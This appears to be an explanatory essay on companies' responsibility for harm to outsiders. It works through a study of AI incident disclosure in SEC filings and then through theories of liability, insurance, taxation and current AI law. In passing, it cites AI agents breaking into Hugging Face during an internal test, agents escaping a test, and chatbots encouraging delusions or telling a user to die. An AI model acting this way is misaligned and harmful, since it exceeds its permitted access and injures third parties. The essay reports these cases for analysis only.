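The legal test is financial materiality: a company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under impact materiality, a company would report risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything. Double materiality requires both kinds of reporting. A mine's dust is financially material only if it could lead to something such as a large fine or lawsuit, but under double materiality the mine would also have to report serious harm to people living downwind.

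The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after, so they could check whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk.

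| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings had disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and concentration of power. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut visits to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

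Companies that disclose many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed 29% of the social system harms beforehand, but they actually disclosed 1%. The gap also appeared within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it is not simply due to differences between companies.

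Allmendinger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that harm to society as a whole rarely gives any one person a claim. People who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy can complain or sue, and filings covered these harms more often, though still less than half the time. Even when companies disclosed the risk of a system failure, they often described only themselves as harmed. They did so for 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations.

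Disclosure has improved since 2022, when 68% of incidents had no matching warning before or after they happened. In the first half of 2026, 26% had none. But 96% of incidents involving social system harms since the start of 2024 have had no matching warning. The new warnings are also mostly general. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

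More specific disclosure might make people safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. A mine's record describes what has happened at that mine, which gives readers more to act on than a general warning that AI may make mistakes.

One of the study's weaknesses is that language models did most of the sorting. Claude Opus 5.5 was the main coder, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked samples. A human coder agreed closely with the main model on 100 incidents (Cohen's kappa of 0.92) and 100 passages (0.89). Kappa allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. This level of agreement is reassuring, but the two models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes in the thousands of cases no human checked.

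Matching by type of risk also has drawbacks. It favors companies, because a vague sentence about AI can count as a warning. Counting a warning about any harm from AI would favor them more and would leave 26% of incidents undisclosed. An undisclosed incident does not show that a company broke the law, and the researchers could not tell whether it cost the company nothing or had a cost that investors never heard about.

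The sample also leaves out much of what matters most for AI. The databases rely on news reports, which favour large companies and English-speaking countries. Misuse and other malicious acts make up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample, largely because the records often don't name a company. The study excludes private companies, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

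Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could use fines to turn harm to outsiders into a financial risk that companies would have to manage and disclose. The authorities would need to find out about the harm from sources other than company filings, which covered fewer than 2% of the incidents.

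## Rules proposed for where a firm's responsibility ends

Even when a company knows it may harm outsiders, the company, courts and governments still have to decide what it owes them. Philosophers have mostly proposed rules about what a company should do. Lawyers and economists have concentrated on who should pay, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

### Profit within the law

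In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman proposes one of the narrowest rules. He argues that executives work for a company's owners and should make them as much money as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers. He compares this to an unelected person setting a tax and deciding how to spend the revenue. He also doubts that someone hired to run a business would know how to solve social problems or what share of the cost the company should fairly bear.

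This rule would have allowed AngloGold Ashanti to spray houses in Obuasi. Friedman accepts that a major employer in a small community may gain from paying for local amenities, for instance by attracting good workers. He objects only to calling such spending a social responsibility. But once the spraying cost more than it saved, under the rule the company would have to stop, even if malaria then returned to the town.

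Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is harder to classify. It may have protected the company from lawsuits and bad publicity, a reason Friedman would accept. He also allows owners to pursue aims other than profit, as the founders of a hospital might. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, so its investors had some warning that it might give up sales.

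Friedman's rule depends on governments making good laws in time. In January 2026, Grok altered photographs to undress the people in them, four months before the federal duty to remove such images took effect. A supporter of Friedman could reply that ethical custom already forbade making the images, and that voters should decide the cases where custom is unclear. His complaint about unelected executives applies to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic chose whom to protect and the people it left out had no say. The complaint is weaker when a company itself causes the harm, because an executive needs no expertise in public policy to stop polluting a river.

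American law does not hold managers strictly to Friedman's rule. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess directors' good-faith business decisions. According to a review in Jotwell, the law professor Wolitz argues that the rule would probably protect managers who spent company money to fulfill a duty to rescue.

### Harm a company causes, contributes to or is linked to

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a company's duties according to how it is connected to a harm. They are not binding law. Under them, companies should look for possible harm to people's rights before it happens, and use their leverage, meaning their ability to change the behaviour of whoever is causing the harm.

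| Connection to the harm | What the company should do | Health example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes it | Stop it and repair the damage | Rock dust that gives miners silicosis | OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face |
| Contributes to it | Stop its own part, use leverage to reduce the rest, and help repair the damage | Crowded mine hostels where tuberculosis spreads | A chatbot that encourages a user's violent delusions |
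| Is linked to it through a business relationship | Use leverage to reduce it, with no duty to repair the damage itself | A mine's contractor that gives sick workers no medical care | A customer that builds a developer's model into an unsafe product for children |

A company with too little leverage should try to gain more, for example by acting together with the contractor's other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.

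Whether a firm contributed to the damage or is only linked to it determines whether it has to help repair it, and the distinction can be hard to draw. If someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and attacks a waterworks, the developer can say it has no relationship with the attacker. The waterworks can answer that publishing the model contributed to the attack. By then the developer has no leverage over the copy. Under the Principles, companies should assess risks in advance, which partly deals with this problem.

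The Principles provide less guidance where a company could cheaply prevent a harm that it has no part in. For example, a mine does not cause the malaria that spreads from a municipal ditch across town, and it may have no business link to the ditch. If it has none, the Principles would not require the mine to drain the ditch, even though it owns diggers that could do the work.

### Special duties to rescue

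Dunfee (2006), in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?*, argues that a company with a unique ability to rescue the victims of a catastrophe must devote substantial resources to doing so, even if it did not cause the harm. His case was AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa. Drug companies controlled a combination therapy that had begun saving lives in the 1990s, while millions of Africans died without it.

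He also says the company owes at least the largest of four amounts: its spending on social projects in its most recent year, its five-year trend, its industry's average and the national average. If those were $40 million, $45 million, $60 million and $30 million, it would owe at least $60 million. Serious financial trouble could justify less, and the company could continue other social projects that were equally justified.

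Nien-hê Hsieh, then a legal studies professor at Wharton, thinks a company should help if the need is urgent, it is well placed to help, and the sacrifice is moderate. His rule, which he set out in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, applies to companies an idea that resembles the duty to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond. One of his examples was Merck, which committed $50 million to an AIDS partnership in Botswana and donated drugs. Some countries already impose such a duty on individuals. *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist* (Friedland, 2015) cites a French law under which people face up to five years in prison if they fail to help someone in danger when they could do so without risk.

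The closest case in AI is software repair. In April 2026, few organisations besides Anthropic had a model that could find so many serious flaws, so Dunfee's rule might have required Anthropic to spend a substantial amount helping others repair them. The rule fits this case imperfectly because the catastrophe had not happened yet. Anthropic also was not unique for long, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month. If the duty applied only to a uniquely capable company, each could point to the other and do nothing. Friedland avoids this problem by making the duty proportional to how uniquely placed a company is, so two capable companies would both owe something.

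Another weakness of Dunfee's formula is that the amount a company owes does not depend on how many people are in danger. A company that has been generous in the past also owes more. But the formula gives managers a figure they can budget for, whereas a duty to rescue everyone in need would have no limit. In *The All-Stakeholders-Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence*, de los Reyes (2022) finds the formula too much like a statute to be convincing. He keeps what he takes to be the intuition behind it, that managers should do as much good as the company can afford after considering all its stakeholders.

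### Responsibility shared by everyone in a structure

*Responsibility and Global Justice*, by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), uses clothing factories as its main example of harms that persist although nobody in particular seems to be at fault. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner asked to improve ventilation could answer that competitors would undercut him, and the retailer could answer that it did not own the factory.

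Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under this model, people are responsible for a particular harm if their voluntary actions caused it, and blaming them tends to excuse everyone else. She would keep it for factory owners who break labour law. But she adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. Those with more power to change the structure have more responsibility, but the victims share it too.

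In southern Africa's gold mines, one company could reduce its own dust, but it could not by itself replace a labour system that sent sick men home to several countries. Under Young's model, the mining companies, the governments, the unions and perhaps the buyers of gold would share responsibility for reforming it. AI developers who say they cannot slow down because their rivals would continue are in a similar position to the factory owners. Under the same model, they would have to help organise a joint slowdown, as Amodei has proposed, rather than simply wait for the others. The comparison is looser for AI because Young was writing about structures that deprive some groups while others gain, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

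Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli reject much of this in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They argue that ordinary liability can already reach many contributors. If two people light separate fires that merge and burn down a house, both are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. They also object that a forward-looking model lets people off too easily. Under such a model, a company that ignored a problem for 20 years would end up with no more responsibility than one that had worked on it throughout.

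Young could reply that the liability model remains available for past wrongs, but this only partly answers the objection, because the law rarely makes anyone liable for failing to join a campaign. She also argues that blame makes people defensive, but Barry and Ferracioli think that blaming Nike made it easier to mobilise consumers against sweatshops. Young's essay leaves open how much each participant has to do, which makes her own model hard to turn into law.

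### Reasonable care and foreseeable harm

Negligence law largely limits a company's responsibility to harm it could have foreseen. The standard American example is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train made him drop a package, which turned out to contain fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and scales some distance away fell on Helen Palsgraf. The court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that pushing the man would endanger her.

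To judge how much care is reasonable when harm is foreseeable, Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If better monitoring cost an AI developer $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $20 million break-in from 10% to 2%, it would prevent an average of $1.6 million of harm a year, so a developer that did without it would be careless by this test. The estimate of harm has to include outsiders' losses, since they bear almost all the harm in a case like this.

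In California's COVID-19 and asbestos rulings, the court found harm to households foreseeable in both cases but recognised a duty only for asbestos, so foreseeability alone does not create a duty. With AI, the greater worry is the first accident of each new type. If nobody could have foreseen it, the victims bear the loss, even though the developer chose to build something whose behaviour it could not predict. In negligence cases, courts also consider how carefully a company carried out an activity, but seldom whether it should have done less of it.

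In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says he thinks negligence liability can still push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Negligence may also be easier to prove than critics fear. Anat Lior, who wrote about applying the *Tarasoff* duty to chatbots, points out that a court could infer fault without examining a self-driving car's software if the car ran a red light.

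### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whether or not they were at fault. Suppose a flaw in an AI model does $10 million of damage a year to 1,000 businesses that use it. Each business could guard against the flaw for $4,000, or $4 million in total, while the developer could correct it for $1 million. Calabresi's rule would make the developer pay for the damage, which would give it a reason to spend the $1 million.

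Who can prevent a harm most cheaply depends on the type of harm. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, an email provider may be able to stop the fraud more cheaply than the developer of the model that wrote the message. If AI agents escape from a developer's own test, hardly anyone but the developer can prevent the damage at a reasonable cost.

Taken literally, the rule could also make a mine responsible for the municipal ditch. If the town would have to pay a contractor $50,000 to drain it and the mine could do it for $10,000 with its own diggers, the mine is the cheaper avoider. It seems unfair to charge the mine for a danger that the town created, but the party that does the work need not bear its cost. The town could pay the mine $20,000 to drain the ditch, and both would be better off. An AI developer cannot make such a deal with millions of strangers, so whom the law charges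 first matters more in that case.

Courts may not know what each precaution costs, especially when the developer holds the information. Weil suggests that this problem can be avoided if the developer has to pay for the harm in any case, because the developer will then look for the cheapest place to reduce it and a judge won't have to. A second problem is that several parties may need to take precautions at once, and those who expect somebody else to pay may become careless.

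### Strict liability, as for wild animals

Weil would hold developers of the most advanced AI liable for the unusual dangers of their work, even if they took reasonable care. Someone who keeps a tiger already has to pay if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. American courts apply similar rules to blasting and crop dusting, because these activities remain dangerous even when done carefully. The liability covers only the danger that makes the activity unusual, so a visitor who trips over the tiger's water bowl would still have to prove negligence. Weil takes the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that reasonable precautions can fail.

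Under this rule, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses. Bills in Rhode Island and New York are narrower. They would make a developer liable if an AI system did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, as long as no user or intermediary intended it or was negligent. They would probably cover an agent that broke into a company on its own, but not a shooting that a chatbot's user planned.

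Strict liability suits silicosis well because the source of a gold miner's disease is rarely in doubt. It would help less with COVID-19, because a worker's wife who caught it would still have to prove where the virus came from.

Calo expects American courts to reject strict liability for AI developers if they regard AI as socially useful. A developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit might also do too little useful work, including safety testing. However, blasting is useful too, and construction companies still do it even though they pay for the windows they break. They include that cost in the price of the building. This is harder for AI developers if a single accident could cost more than the developer is worth.

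### Harms that liability handles badly

A lawsuit works best when one company has done serious damage to a few people who know about it. If AI-written spam costs each of 10 million people $5, the total is $50 million, but nobody will go to court over $5. A class action can combine such claims if the harm came from a single identifiable source. If the harm is a general loss of reliable news, there may be nobody with a claim.

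It is also hard to prove who caused a harm with many possible sources, such as the infections around meat plants. Courts sometimes make this easier. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay damages in proportion to its market share. That solution works when products are interchangeable. AI models differ in their safeguards, so dividing damages this way would make a careful developer pay as much as a careless one with the same market share.

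The contributors may also be in different countries. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the patient may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also liable.

Finally, a company cannot pay out more than it has. A developer worth $50 billion might do work that carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but bankruptcy limits the developer's loss to $50 billion, so it expects to lose only $50 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost.

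To correct this, Weil suggests that when a smaller accident happens, courts could add punitive damages for the disaster that the same conduct might have caused. In the example, the developer could never pay for $950 million of the expected annual harm. If the same conduct had a 10% chance each year of causing a minor break-in, damages of $9.5 billion per break-in would make up the difference. American courts would probably refuse to award so much. The U.S. Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss, and if the break-in did $5 million of damage, this award would be 1,900 times the loss.

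### Insurance and pooling

Compulsory insurance would pay for harm that a developer could not afford to cover itself. Weil would require it as soon as a company starts using a model internally, or even earlier, since the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. But insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Insurers try to prevent this by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards.

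Whether insurance reduces harm overall depends on how well insurers get the firms they cover to reduce risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because the market already gives companies some reason to protect their customers. He recommends requiring a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. Ideally they would use a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so that each developer would share the cost of the others' accidents and have a reason to watch the other developers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research.

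Nuclear power in the United States already has a pool of this kind. Each reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about further losses.

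The cap amounts to a subsidy, since victims or taxpayers bear whatever exceeds it. For a $1 trillion disaster, a pool of $16 billion would cover 1.6% of the damage. But bankruptcy would cap a single company's payments anyway, often at less than the pool could pay. A cap is therefore easier to defend if the pool is larger than any one member could afford.

South Africa's gold companies pooled money for silicosis only in the 2019 settlement, after the damage was done. An insurance scheme set up earlier could have charged dustier mines more while there was still time to improve them. Insurers would find AI harder to price because they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from, and because a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once.

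### Taxes that pay for public remedies

A tax on a harmful spillover makes a company pay without anyone having to trace a particular injury to it. Ideally, the tax on each unit of the spillover would equal the harm that unit does. A tax on the dust in South African mines could have paid for clinics in the districts the workers came from, and a widow would not have had to prove which mine made her husband ill. American vaccine makers pay a similar tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The money compensates people injured by covered vaccines, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

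Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three purposes for taxes on AI: discouraging harmful activity, compensating the people it harms, and paying for oversight. Governments already know how to collect taxes, and Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while many other bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

Their clearest example is the effect of data centres on neighbours' electricity bills. Utilities build for the demand they expect, and if a data centre uses less than planned, other customers may have to cover the cost. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A tax on electricity use would encourage companies to make their models more efficient, and a tax on reserved capacity would encourage them to predict their demand better.

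Catastrophic risk is much harder to tax. A tax on computing power would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one, and companies might move the work abroad. Faivre and Cen also think taxes are poorly suited to some rights violations, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, because a company should not be able to buy permission to commit them. These objections matter less if the tax is mainly meant to raise money. A modest levy on AI companies could pay inspectors, or the volunteers who repair open-source software, even if nobody could calculate exactly how much harm each company does.

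### What current law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include harm to public health, public security and society as a whole, so the duties also protect people who don't use the models. Developers that break these rules can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

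California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and it protects employees who report dangers. But the law largely lets each company choose its own standards. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, a threshold far above the killing of Suzanne Adams and the known losses at Hugging Face.

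Both laws require firms to look for harm, with a duty much like the one in the UN Guiding Principles, and penalties under both go to public authorities. Neither imposes strict liability, requires insurance or creates a fund for victims. The European law generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a prototype like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. According to Weil, most AI regulation begins only when a company releases a model.

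Compensation therefore depends mainly on ordinary liability law. Tran notes that the EU never adopted a proposed directive on AI liability. From December 2026, a separate directive on defective products will make it easier to claim for harm from commercial AI software. It covers only claims by individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

The state remains responsible for tasks that no single developer can perform. It has to check whether companies' reports are true, compel rivals that would not act voluntarily, and keep hospitals and water supplies running after an attack. Tran doubts that governments should underwrite private technological risks where the public benefit is unclear, unlike with vaccination. But if an AI accident cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay, the state would have to cover the rest or leave the victims to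 bear it.
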